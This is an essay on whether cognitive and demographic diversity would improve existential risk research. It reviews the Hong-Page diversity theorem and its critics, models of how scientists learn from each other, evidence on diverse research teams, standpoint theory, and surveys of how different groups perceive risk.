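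More variety therefore does not always reduce the group's error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that both terms come from the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. In one of his examples, the variance more than triples and the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. The identity guarantees that the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, but a group can still do worse than its best member. In the first group, for example, the person who guessed 8 has a squared error of only 4.

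If existential risk researchers all overestimate the danger from AI, adding sceptics would improve the field's average estimate. Adding people who are even more worried would also make the field more varied, but it would make the estimate worse. The reverse is true if the researchers all underestimate the danger, so nobody can tell which newcomers would help without some idea of how large the danger is.

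### Hong and Page's search model

Hong and Page (2004) asked in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* whether a team of randomly chosen problem-solvers could beat a team of the best ones. Their problem-solvers search a set of possible solutions, such as engine designs, for the one with the highest value.

In the main computer experiment, 2,000 solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every problem-solver has a search rule of three different numbers from 1 to 12. One with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the solution one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same for four steps and eleven steps. It repeats this cycle until none of the three checks finds a higher value. In a group, members take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until none of them can find a better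 solution.

There are 1,320 possible rules (12 × 11 × 10). Hong and Page ranked them by the average value each reached, then compared a group of the best with a group chosen at random. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

| Group size | Longest step | Best performers | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best performers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. In groups of 20, the top performers were more varied, and the randomly chosen group's lead over them shrank.

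The problem-solvers hardly differed in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 working alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing members at random lowered the group's average ability very little. It would fall much further if an institute chose its epidemiologists at random from the public.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. It rests on four main assumptions:

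- Nobody ever moves to a worse solution.
- Nobody working alone always finds the best solution.
- Whenever one person is stuck short of the best solution, someone in the population can improve on it.
- One problem-solver performs better on average than any other.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random group beats the same number of top performers when both are drawn from a sufficiently large pool. The random group almost certainly includes someone who can help at each sticking point, so it almost certainly reaches the best solution. The top performers in a very large pool are all copies of the single best problem-solver, who sometimes fails. Hong and Page say the exact copies are an artefact of the simplified version they published, and that in a more general version the top performers are similar but not identical.

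### Thompson's critique and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagined a population of six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls produce a group that almost certainly includes all six. Ten thousand rolls produce so many copies of the best problem-solver that the top fifty are all copies of it. The first group does better because it has the best problem-solver and five others, while fifty copies of the best do no better than one. Real groups don't contain exact copies of one person, and even fifty very similar people would divide up the work.

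Thompson also found that the theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, a gap that Page and others easily repaired. Her more serious objection was to the simulation. She built groups that were as varied as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the random groups had benefited from randomness, which often improves algorithms, and not from variety.

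Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran the simulation 1,000 times with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They traced Thompson's finding to the measure of variety, which compares rules position by position and so counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both use the same three steps. They then built groups without randomness to cover as many different steps as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. So the result does come from variety, in the sense that the members try more steps between them.

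The charge of triviality is harder to answer. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the theorem to defend democracy. In the draft paper *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (2024), she and Ryota Sakai reply that the premises of every theorem contain its conclusion, and that people can still find the conclusion surprising. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem as mathematics, but it gives no reason to think that a real committee or research field satisfies the premises.

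### When experts do better

On Hong and Page's circle, the value of one solution does not help predict the value of the next. Grim and colleagues point out that the top performers on one circle have no particular advantage on another, so their success reflects luck more than expertise. By contrast, someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also do well with next year's.

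Grim and colleagues modeled this kind of expertise by making the circle smoother. They set random values only at intervals and joined them with straight lines. Groups of top performers began to beat random groups once these points were more than about four steps apart on average. Skill also carried over from one circle to another. The best rules nearly always included a step of 1, which lets a searcher climb the nearest slope, and, on smoother circles, a step of 12, which can take the searcher across a valley.

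The experts' lead was small, and it disappeared when more search methods were available. At an average spacing of six steps, the experts scored 0.760 out of 1 and the random groups 0.756. At a spacing of eight, the random groups moved ahead again once methods could include steps of up to 24. When there are more methods to choose from, similar experts cover a smaller share of them.

Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, looked for the best mix of experts and people with other methods. When members worked as a relay on smoother circles, the best groups were 80–90% experts. When all the members searched at once and then adopted the best solution anyone had found, the best share fell to 30–50%. Even in the relay, replacing one or two members of a nine-expert group with people who used other methods improved its results.

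Landemore and Sakai searched 2,662 publications for work on these models and found eight papers with relevant simulations. Varied groups won on the least predictable problems in all eight, though one paper also included a variant in which they did not. Experts usually won on highly predictable problems. Five of the eight papers use the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability but think these models can't reliably show when.

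### From the theorem to democracy and existential risk

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) argues that a democracy's collective intelligence depends more on the cognitive diversity of its citizens than on their individual ability. Nobody can select the right experts in advance because nobody knows which problems politics will bring, so the easiest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone.

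The last step is the weakest. A critic on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) objected that the theorem's support for diversity doesn't imply that it is best for every citizen to take part. Page himself requires participants to have some understanding of the problem. Romaniega makes the same point with a rival theorem. In it, one member of a highly varied group moves to a worse solution in one situation. Another member may reverse the move, and the group can then get stuck in disagreement. A less varied group whose members never make things worse always reaches the best solution. Romaniega uses this theorem to show how much the conclusion depends on small changes to the assumptions. He doesn't claim that it describes real societies either.

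Landemore has since moderated her position. She and Sakai would leave the most uncertain political questions to ordinary citizens by default, and give experts more power as questions become more predictable.

Cremer and Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, after Thompson's critique and the simulations of expertise by Holman et al. and Grim et al. They cite Hong and Page for the claim that diversity improves accuracy more than better individuals do, but mention none of the conditions. They then cite Landemore's argument for democracy and infer that a more cognitively diverse field would predict more accurately how humanity might die out.

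Hong and Page's theorem fits Cremer and Kemp's case badly because it assumes that all the problem-solvers agree on how good each solution is, whereas Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about this. If people who disagreed took turns working on a solution, one might undo the change another had just made. Hong and Page's model doesn't show whether recruiting people with different values, as Cremer and Kemp want, would make the field more accurate. Cremer and Kemp's argument about legitimacy is a better reason to include such people.

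A more modest claim still holds. In comments on the result, Mayo-Wilson takes it to show that choosing the best individuals does not always produce the best team. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* similarly concludes that diversity doesn't trump ability but can help people continue from where others stop. An institute with ten excellent moral philosophers might therefore gain more from a good volcanologist than from an eleventh philosopher, even if the philosopher were the stronger candidate by most academic standards.

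### Networks of scientists

Hong and Page's problem-solvers see immediately whether a new solution is better. Scientists usually have to learn from noisy evidence, and they may abandon a correct theory after a few unlucky results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

In the model, scientists choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round, each scientist tests whichever treatment they think is better, sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their beliefs. Early bad luck with the new treatment can persuade everyone to drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

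When all the scientists saw all the results, they agreed quickly but were more likely to choose the worse treatment. When each heard from only two neighbours, unlucky results spread more slowly, so someone was more likely to still be testing the new treatment when better results arrived.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found a second way to get this benefit. Scientists who started with strong and differing beliefs gave up their preferred treatments more slowly, even when they saw everyone's results. But when these stubborn scientists also communicated little, they kept disagreeing indefinitely instead of settling on the better treatment. Disagreement helped the community only if it lasted long enough for evidence to accumulate and then ended.

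*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, found that slower communication helps a science mainly when learning is difficult, because the community is small, each study collects little data, or the treatments are almost equally good. Existential risk studies resembles this case more than most fields do, because it is small and has little data. Many of its researchers also read the same forums and circulate the same documents, so an early mistake could reach nearly everyone before anyone had tested the alternative.

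These models assume that scientists trust one another's data. O'Connor and James Weatherall dropped this assumption in *Scientific Polarization* (2018). The scientists in their model give less weight to evidence from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. With enough distrust, the community splits into lasting camps and fewer scientists end up with the correct belief, because those who are wrong ignore the results that could correct them. A risk institute that hired dissenters and then discounted their work could lose most of the benefit of hiring them.

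However, some caution between groups may help. In *Diversity, Trust, and Conformity* (2022), Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel simulated communities with two social groups whose members had the same skills and information. Mixed communities sometimes did better than uniform ones because their members were less inclined to conform to each other. Demographic variety could therefore improve a field's work even if, for example, women and men approached its problems in the same way. But if the two groups stopped trusting each other entirely, they would act as two smaller communities, each with only part of the evidence.

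### Demographic variety and research quality

Most of these models are about how people think, and people of different genders or races don't necessarily think differently. Hong and Page consider it plausible that identity affects how people approach problems, but they warn that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust. Finding out whether mixed teams do better research therefore requires data.

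*Gender-Diverse Teams Produce More Novel and Higher-Impact Scientific Ideas* (Yang Yang and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of gender, covers 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Papers by mixed teams were more novel, and more often among the most cited, than papers by same-gender teams of the same size. Larger mixed teams were about 15% more likely, in relative terms, to produce highly cited papers. If 5% of papers by same-gender teams were highly cited, for example, 5.75% of papers by mixed teams would be. The advantage persisted when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist, so better scientists joining mixed teams doesn't fully explain it.

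Bedoor AlShebli, Talal Rahwan and Wei Lee Woon analysed more than 9 million papers in *The Preeminence of Ethnic Diversity in Scientific Collaboration* (2018). They inferred ethnicity from names and compared papers by ethnically diverse teams with similar papers by less diverse teams. The more diverse teams' papers had about 11% more impact, measured by citations. Scientists with ethnically diverse collaborators had about 48% more impact than similar scientists without them. Ethnic diversity was more strongly associated with citations than diversity of gender, age, institution or discipline.

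Neither study randomly assigned scientists to teams, so several other factors could explain the results. Successful scientists attract collaborators from many countries, which could account for much of the 48%. Well-funded laboratories can recruit internationally and produce more cited work. A team whose members belong to several professional networks may get more citations because more people hear about its paper. Comparing similar papers or following the same scientist removes some of these differences, but a scientist may still choose a different kind of team for her most promising project.

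Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but they usually involve work unlike the study of existential risk. For *The Impact of Gender Diversity on the Performance of Business Teams* (2013), Sander Hoogendoorn, Hessel Oosterbeek and Mirjam van Praag randomly assigned business students to start-up companies with different shares of women. Teams with equal numbers of men and women had higher sales and profits than mostly male teams. However, running a student company has little in common with estimating the risk of nuclear war.

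Across all kinds of teams, the average association between diversity and performance is close to zero. Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined results from more than 600 reports in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024). Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all correlated positively with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1, so each type of diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The association was somewhat stronger for complex and creative tasks, which include most research. An institute that changed only the make-up of its teams would probably see a small improvement at best.

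A field may also fail to use newcomers' ideas. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), Bas Hofstra and colleagues followed about 1.2 million people who received American doctorates between 1977 and 2015. They counted a thesis as novel if it linked concepts that nobody had linked before. Students from groups underrepresented in their discipline made more of these links, but other scholars adopted their links less often. The difference might be partly because their links were less useful. If bias explains the rest, a field that recruits more widely but keeps citing the same people will gain less than it could.

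### Research without quick feedback

Existential risk researchers rarely find out whether they were right, which limits what they can learn from these results. If one researcher thinks engineered viruses are the greatest danger and another thinks it is the fragility of food supplies, they have no score to show whose answer is better. Nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction the way the scientists in Zollman's model test treatments. The averaging identity holds without feedback, but researchers can't use it to check whether their errors offset each other.

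Landemore and Sakai's review may not favour a varied group for existential risk research, even though the field's problems are so unpredictable. In the simulations, a problem is unpredictable when neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, but the searchers can still measure each value perfectly once they reach it. Risk researchers, however, may be unable to recognise an excellent proposal even when it is in front of them.

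Citations are also a poorer measure of quality in such a field. In medicine, a highly cited treatment has usually survived some testing. If most people who write about existential risk share a moral view, they may cite a paper because it supports that view, and a newcomer's better argument could go uncited for years.

Researchers can check their answers to some of the field's questions within months or years. They can grow crops under reduced sunlight, test whether an AI model follows safety instructions, or compare a model of trade disruption with what happened after a real eruption. A varied team can try several approaches to such questions and keep the best, much as in the models of varied groups. Varied starting beliefs about the probability of extinction this century would still make it harder for one untested assumption to become the consensus. But there will be little evidence to settle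 the resulting disagreements, so they could last indefinitely, as they did among the stubborn scientists in Zollman's model.

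## Whether social position affects what researchers notice

Standpoint theory is the view that social position shapes what people can easily know, and that critical reflection from a marginalised position can reveal things that more powerful people miss. If it is right, demographic diversity could bring a field new questions even when all its members have the same training. The theory gives a good reason for research on catastrophe to involve people who have lived through famine, epidemics or state collapse, but it is much less helpful for events that nobody has experienced.

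### What the theory claims

*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) traces the idea to Hegel, who examined the master-slave relationship from the slave's side, and to Marx, Engels and György Lukács, who did the same for workers. In the 1970s several feminists independently adapted it to gender. *The Feminist Standpoint* (Hartsock, 2020), first published in 1983, argued that women's lives differed systematically from men's because of the work women did as mothers and in meeting their households' basic needs. Hartsock thought this division of labour was enough to begin a feminist standpoint, though not to complete one.

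Standpoint theory starts from the claim that knowledge is socially situated. Wylie (2003) explains in *Why Standpoint Matters* that people's place in a system of power affects the work they do, the people they deal with and the concepts they have for understanding both. Harding gives an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the cleaning and caring that left men free for abstract work, and the better women did it, the less men noticed it as work. Men could then regard it as part of nature rather than something for sociologists to explain.

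In *Standpoint Theory*, Wylie and Sismondo say the most controversial claim is that some social positions can give people a better perspective, not just a different one. Wylie illustrates it with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a novel by Barbara Neely, who uncovers the murderous secrets of the rich white family that employs her. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there. Her safety depends on judging them accurately, she can check her guesses with other Black people who know the town, and she has no stake in the family's good opinion of itself. Blanche is as perceptive as Neely chose to make her, but the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins made similar observations about real domestic workers.

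Oppressed people's social position helps them understand some things but not others. Wylie notes that workers in a Mexican border factory may know exactly how managers get the most work out of them without knowing why the factory moved there from West Virginia. Oppression often deprives people of the education and information they would need to explain it.

A standpoint is also more than a social position, because people achieve it by working out how power affects what they and others believe. Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade* that if marginalisation automatically brought insight, it would be hard to explain why some marginalised people accept oppressive ideas. Milanovich (2025) adds in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* that someone with a critical standpoint interprets marginalised people's beliefs rather than simply accepting them.

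People outside marginalised groups can do some of this work too. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. In her account, marginalised lives supply research problems but not solutions, which may lie elsewhere, such as in the beliefs and actions of policymakers.

### Longino's view of objectivity

The philosopher Helen Longino reaches a similar conclusion about uniform groups without giving any social position an advantage. Her argument in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the point that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, a correlation between high levels of a hormone and a certain behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if hormones regulate such behaviour and are not just a by-product of it. Scientists seldom state such assumptions, and social values can enter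 science through them.

For Longino, objectivity therefore depends on how a community handles criticism. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions:

- The community has recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism, so it does more than tolerate dissent.
- It has public standards for judging theories and deciding which criticisms are relevant.
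- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement results from argument and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters. This does not give a novice the same say as a specialist on every subject.

Criticism within a community can remove one person's odd assumption, because someone else will not share it, but is unlikely to remove an assumption that everyone shares. Longino warns that a shared assumption may even become stronger, because it persists in a community that seems good at catching errors. Harding similarly argues that when different observers repeat an experiment, differences in their values show up as differences in their results, but the effects of values they share do not.

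Longino's solution is criticism from outside. When an outsider exposes an assumption, researchers should become less confident in it, but they may keep it if it still serves their aims, because exposing an assumption does not refute it. For example, if an outsider persuaded existential risk researchers that their concern for humanity's long-term potential rests on a contestable moral view, they could go on working to protect that potential, but they would have less reason to present this as the obvious goal for everyone.

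Of Longino's conditions, existential risk studies best meets the one requiring public venues for criticism, since anyone can criticise its work on the EA Forum. Criticism has had some effect, and parts of the field now draw on disaster research. Equal intellectual authority is harder to achieve in a field with so few large funders.

Longino and the standpoint theorists might recruit different people. *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (Kristen Intemann, 2010) finds that standpoint theory and feminist empiricism, Longino's school, now have much in common. They still disagree about which kind of diversity improves science and what role ethical and political values can play, and Intemann proposes merging them. Longino wants all relevant perspectives represented, so an institute full of secular utilitarians might gain as much from a Catholic theologian as from a refugee.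 Harding would put more weight on starting research from the refugee's life.

### Women in archaeology

In archaeology, for example, the questions changed when new people entered the field. Archaeologists had long neglected questions about women and gender in past societies. The first "Archaeology of Gender" conference took place in 1989, and research on the subject then grew quickly. Wylie reports that the researchers, most of them women, put these questions on the discipline's agenda and challenged sexist assumptions in virtually every active area of it. Harding's example of the sort of theory feminists disputed is that only "Man the Hunter" made important contributions to distinctively human history.

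Feminism seems to be only part of the explanation, since nearly half of those who attended the 1989 conference disavowed any connection with it. Wylie thinks their social position mattered in its own right. They belonged to the first cohorts of archaeologists in which women made up more than 20%, and their presence in a very masculine profession disrupted its assumptions about gender. Some developed a feminist standpoint by doing the research.

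Other explanations also fit these facts. By 1989 the women's movement had raised questions about gender in many disciplines, so archaeologists might have taken them up even if few women had joined the field. They could have done so without calling themselves feminists. Newcomers of any kind may also choose neglected topics because established researchers already dominate the others. Comparing countries where women entered archaeology early with those where they entered late might help to separate these explanations. Wylie's account does make it unlikely that deliberate feminist politics was the only cause.

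In archaeology, the newcomers' gender was also directly relevant to the subject, because half the people in past societies were women. A researcher's gender has no such connection with the orbit of an asteroid. Social position probably matters most when researchers study something that people in that position have experienced.

### Applying it to catastrophe

Most existential risk researchers work in rich countries, and many have probably never seen shops, hospitals and courts all stop working. They can read about a famine but may not think to ask about things that anyone living through it would notice. A survivor may know what families sell first, which officials take bribes and when neighbours stop sharing food. Someone who has lived through an epidemic may know why people hid their sick relatives from the authorities. Researchers need this kind of knowledge to judge whether a disaster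 would grow into a wider collapse.

According to standpoint theory, living through a famine is not enough to give someone a standpoint. Survivors would still have to compare their experiences and ask why the famine hit them and not others. Like the factory workers, they might know little about distant causes, such as another country's ban on grain exports.

Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023), who are both disabled, make a similar case for existential risk research in *We Have to Include Everyone*, mainly about disabled people. They suggest that the experts on adapting to climate change may live in the Arctic, the tropics and on small islands, and that prisoners and people affected by autonomous weapons may understand some harms of AI better than technical experts do.

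Wells-Jensen and Beard's most useful example concerns the survivors of a global catastrophe. As a rule of thumb, natural disasters injure about three people for each one they kill, and wars about nine. If those ratios held for a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, between a third and all of the survivors would be injured. They acknowledge that the ratios vary widely, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for a pandemic or a failed harvest. But the example raises the practical question of how a largely disabled population would run farms and power stations, which researchers are unlikely to ask if they think of disabled people only as people to rescue.

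Wells-Jensen and Beard also challenge the field's links with transhumanism. To a transhumanist, removing an impairment may seem an obvious improvement. Many disabled people would rather have respect and accommodation, and some fear being dismissed as irrational if they refuse an enhancement. Even if disabled people are wrong about a particular technology, they may be well placed to notice that calling it an "improvement" rests on a contestable assumption.

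Other parts of the argument are weaker. Wells-Jensen and Beard suggest that disabled people may have traits that make good forecasters, such as adaptability and realism, but they know of no research on the question. They also cite Eugene Rabinowitch, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat, who made major contributions to nuclear safety. They say the Manhattan Project kept the three away from much of its work because they were European refugees. But all three were trained scientists, so their expertise may explain their contributions just as well as their outsider status does.

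The field may already be unusually varied in neurodiversity and mental health, which counts of gender and race miss. Wells-Jensen and Beard cite a survey of readers of Slate Star Codex, the predecessor of Astral Codex Ten, that found high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety. Many existential risk researchers read the blog, but the survey covered its whole readership, so it is only weak evidence about them.

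### Events without precedent

Nobody has lived through human extinction or a takeover by AI, so nobody can draw on experience of either. A 2026 conference panel listed by NomadIT describes a disconnect between abstract, highly uncertain threats and the present in which people must act. It proposes exercises that bring possible futures into the present. These may help people compare priorities, but they can't replace experience of a real catastrophe.

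Some scholars argue that the world has already ended for some peoples. A speaker on a University of Oxford podcast (2026) described colonialism as an apocalypse and many Indigenous peoples as living in its aftermath. Their history may show how a community keeps going after it loses most of its members and institutions. It is also a reason to question the habit of treating catastrophe as a future event that counts only if it affects the whole species. But colonised peoples survived in a world where other people were still farming and trading, so their experience is weak evidence of how likely an engineered virus is to kill everyone.

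Social position might affect how people think about the causes of an unprecedented disaster. Cremer and Kemp claim that the techno-utopian approach fits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. Wylie writes that privileged people may be invested in not knowing some things. If both are right, people who don't profit from a dangerous technology may be quicker to ask whether anyone should build it. But much of the field has warned of disaster from AI while taking money from technology fortunes, so a comfortable position doesn't always stop people from asking that question.

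### Objections and replies

Critics have accused standpoint theorists of essentialism, the belief that all women share a nature that makes them think alike. Wylie doubts that any of them held this belief. If it appears anywhere, she says, it is in Hartsock's early use of psychoanalytic theory to explain how people absorb gender roles. Harding criticised that approach in 1986, pointing out that the traits some feminists attributed to women closely resembled those that advocates of an African world view attributed to African men as well as women. Standpoint theorists now generally hold that no single life is typical of a group.

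An institute that hires one Kenyan researcher to provide "the African view" has therefore misunderstood the theory. Her colleagues may expect her to speak for all of Africa, even on subjects far from her expertise, while they continue their own research. They may also take her presence as proof that the institute has solved its homogeneity problem. Wells-Jensen and Beard report that people sometimes cite disabled scientists like them as evidence that discrimination is over. They warn against box-ticking and want institutions to seek a real plurality of opinions, even if it leads to conflict.

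Harding's view that anyone can start from marginalised lives would spread this burden by making every researcher responsible for asking the questions. It could also give an institute an excuse to interview famine survivors and publish what they know without hiring any of them. The archaeology case suggests that sharing the responsibility would not be enough. Men could have studied gender in past societies at any time, but they largely neglected it until more women joined the profession.

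It is harder to say which standpoint has the advantage. According to the blog post *The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), Lukács could argue that workers understood society better than their employers because an inevitable revolution would prove them right, but few people would accept that argument now.

Wylie proposes judging each case by ordinary scientific standards, such as whether a claim fits the evidence and how much it explains. Under this approach, different social positions may help with different questions. The approach works fairly well for famine, because researchers can compare survivors' accounts with food prices and death records, but it doesn't work for estimates of the probability of human extinction, which nobody can check.

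*Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026), a later post on the same blog, offers a simpler explanation. It accepts Collins's claim that white male sociologists missed important parts of social life, but attributes the special value of Black women's insights to their earlier absence from sociology. It recommends including a wide range of experience.

The two explanations have different implications for hiring. The effective altruism movement, for example, has few members old enough to have run a ministry or a power grid. Standpoint theory gives no special reason to recruit such people, because they are not marginalised. If what matters is a group's absence from the field, however, the field may need them as much as it needs famine survivors. This simpler explanation is probably a better guide for a field with so many gaps, though it puts less emphasis on why powerless groups are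 so often left out.

Many scientists would object that evidence should decide whether a claim is true, whoever makes it. Standpoint theorists can largely agree. Harding rejects the idea that all beliefs are equally valid. Longino notes that feminist scientists discredited research on supposed biological causes of sex differences by exposing its faulty designs and statistics. Her examples of such scientists include a man, Richard Lewontin.

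Social position matters more when researchers choose a question and decide what would count as evidence than when they test an answer. Those early choices are especially important in existential risk studies, where there is often too little evidence to correct a bad one. An institute could reasonably change what it studies in response to a survivor of state collapse, even before anyone has shown that she is right. Her experience would not give it a comparable reason to prefer her estimate of the probability of extinction.

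## Whether different people see different risks

In American surveys, white men rate most dangers lower than women and people of colour do. In international surveys, the most feared risks vary somewhat by region. Most of these differences are modest. Among effective altruists, involvement in the movement predicts people's priorities better than gender or race does. A field that recruited more widely might therefore still rank the risks much as it does now.

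People can rank dangers differently because they disagree about probabilities, because they value different things, or because some of them have thought of a danger that others have not. Only the third reason bears directly on whether a field has overlooked a risk. If one researcher puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% and another at 10%, for example, both have considered it.

### The white male effect

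*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) analysed telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans from the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, climate change, alcohol and suntanning, from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women for all 25 hazards and lower ratings than nonwhite men for 20. Nonwhite men and women differed on only one, stress. Researchers call this pattern the white male effect.

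The effect was consistent but not large. Across all the hazards, men's ratings averaged 2.9 and women's 3.1. The effect hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for income, education, age, politics and people's sense of control over their own health. They also doubted that biology could explain it, because a biological difference between the sexes should appear among nonwhite people too.

Flynn and colleagues traced the effect to the 246 of 616 white men who gave the lowest ratings. Without them, the average for white men matched the average for everyone else. This match is weak evidence that low ratings cluster among white men, because the researchers chose the number 246 to produce it, and removing enough low scorers from any low-scoring group will raise its average to the level of the others. Better evidence is that white men made up over two-thirds of the lowest-scoring quarter of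 respondents but only 41% of the sample.

The 246 men were more educated, had higher incomes and were more conservative than the other respondents. About 63% of them trusted the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear power plants, compared with 40% of the others. They were also more likely to agree that future generations can take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies (64% compared with 47%).

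In *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) reported a new national survey in which white men's views again differed from those of other groups, although Asian men's views were close to theirs on some risks. A smaller study found that Taiwanese-American men also rated health and technology risks low, so the name "white male effect" may be too narrow.

Later American studies mostly support the pattern. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* found it in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana, where white men's unusual acceptance of risk again accounted for much of the difference. *The racial and ethnic gap in behavioral measures rivals the gender gap* examined willingness to take risks and to compete, which is related to risk perception but distinct from it. The gender gaps among white Americans did not appear in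 the same form among Black Americans.

Evidence from other countries is mostly about gender. In a Canadian survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, women gave higher risk ratings than men to 37 of 38 hazards, all but heart pacemakers. *A Study of the Perception of Health Risks among College Students* found a similar gap in China for almost every hazard. These results show that the gender gap also exists outside the United States, but they don't test whether a country's dominant ethnic group has its own version of the white male effect.

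### Worldview and experience

Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007) that people dismiss claims of danger that threaten their way of life. Someone who respects traditional authority and free markets may hear a warning about industrial pollution as an attack on the people who run industry. In a hierarchical culture those people are mostly white men, so white men with these views have the most status to lose.

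They tested this idea in a 2004 telephone survey of 1,844 Americans. Respondents answered 32 questions that placed them on two scales, from egalitarian to hierarchical and from solidaristic (favouring collective responsibility) to individualistic. They also rated the dangers of nuclear power, global warming and pollution. The table shows average concern about these three risks, using figures from a draft of the study, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005). The standard deviation within most groups was between 0.5 and 0.65.

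| Group | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Among egalitarian solidarists, the differences by race and gender were too small to be significant. Among hierarchical individualists, white men were much less concerned than everyone else. About half of the white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 8% of the Black men. That 8% was only about a dozen people, so the survey provides little evidence about how Black men with this worldview see risk.

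The difference between white men at the two ends of the table (0.62) is about twice the overall difference between white men and white women (0.30). If the same holds for researchers, an institute's view of risk depends more on its staff's worldview than on their gender.

People's circumstances may also matter. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) examined whether feeling vulnerable and experiencing discrimination could explain the effect. According to Kahan and colleagues' summary, these attitudes explain part of the effect, but race and gender still predict risk ratings after accounting for them. *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk* found that Black and Hispanic residents of Houston worried more about air pollution than white residents did. After the researchers controlled for social factors and actual exposure to pollution, the gap between Hispanic and white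 residents was no longer significant, but the gap between Black and white residents remained.

The white men who study existential risk are probably unusual among white men. The men who account for the effect in these surveys trust the people who manage technology and think future generations can cope, so few of them are likely to choose a career in preventing extinction. The surveys therefore don't show that existential risk researchers underrate danger because many of them are white men, and surveys of people in or near the field are a better guide.

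### Rankings around the world

The United Nations' *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) compares regions using a survey from early 2024. Its 1,111 respondents came from 136 countries and included government representatives, risk experts, businesspeople and members of civil society organisations. They rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm much of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score.

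Failure to act on climate change came first, with a score of 37.2. Four risks close to the field's main concerns had similar scores: biological risks (32.3), a new pandemic (32.1), weapons of mass destruction (31.1) and AI together with other frontier technologies (31.0). AI came 17th. The table shows the regions where selected risks ranked in the top ten.

| Risk | Regions that ranked it in their top ten |
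|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | All seven |
| Large-scale war | Europe and North America; North Africa and Western Asia; Sub-Saharan Africa |
| New pandemic | Sub-Saharan Africa; Eastern and South-Eastern Asia |
| Biological risks | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Latin America and the Caribbean |
| AI and frontier technologies | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; North Africa and Western Asia |
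| Weapons of mass destruction | North Africa and Western Asia |
| Global financial crisis | Sub-Saharan Africa; Latin America and the Caribbean |

These regional differences are easy to exaggerate. In the overall ranking, fewer than two points separate the 10th risk from the 19th, so a small change in opinion can move a risk into or out of the top ten. The samples are also uneven, with 514 people from Europe and North America but only 71 from North Africa and Western Asia, and 27 from Oceania.

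AI, pandemics, biological risks and weapons of mass destruction all ranked outside the survey's top ten risks in Europe and North America, where most existential risk researchers work. Living in a rich Western country therefore can't by itself explain why the field concentrates on them. The main reason is more likely the field's interest in the worst possible outcomes, which the survey did not cover. Its definition of AI risk listed inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples but did not mention extinction.

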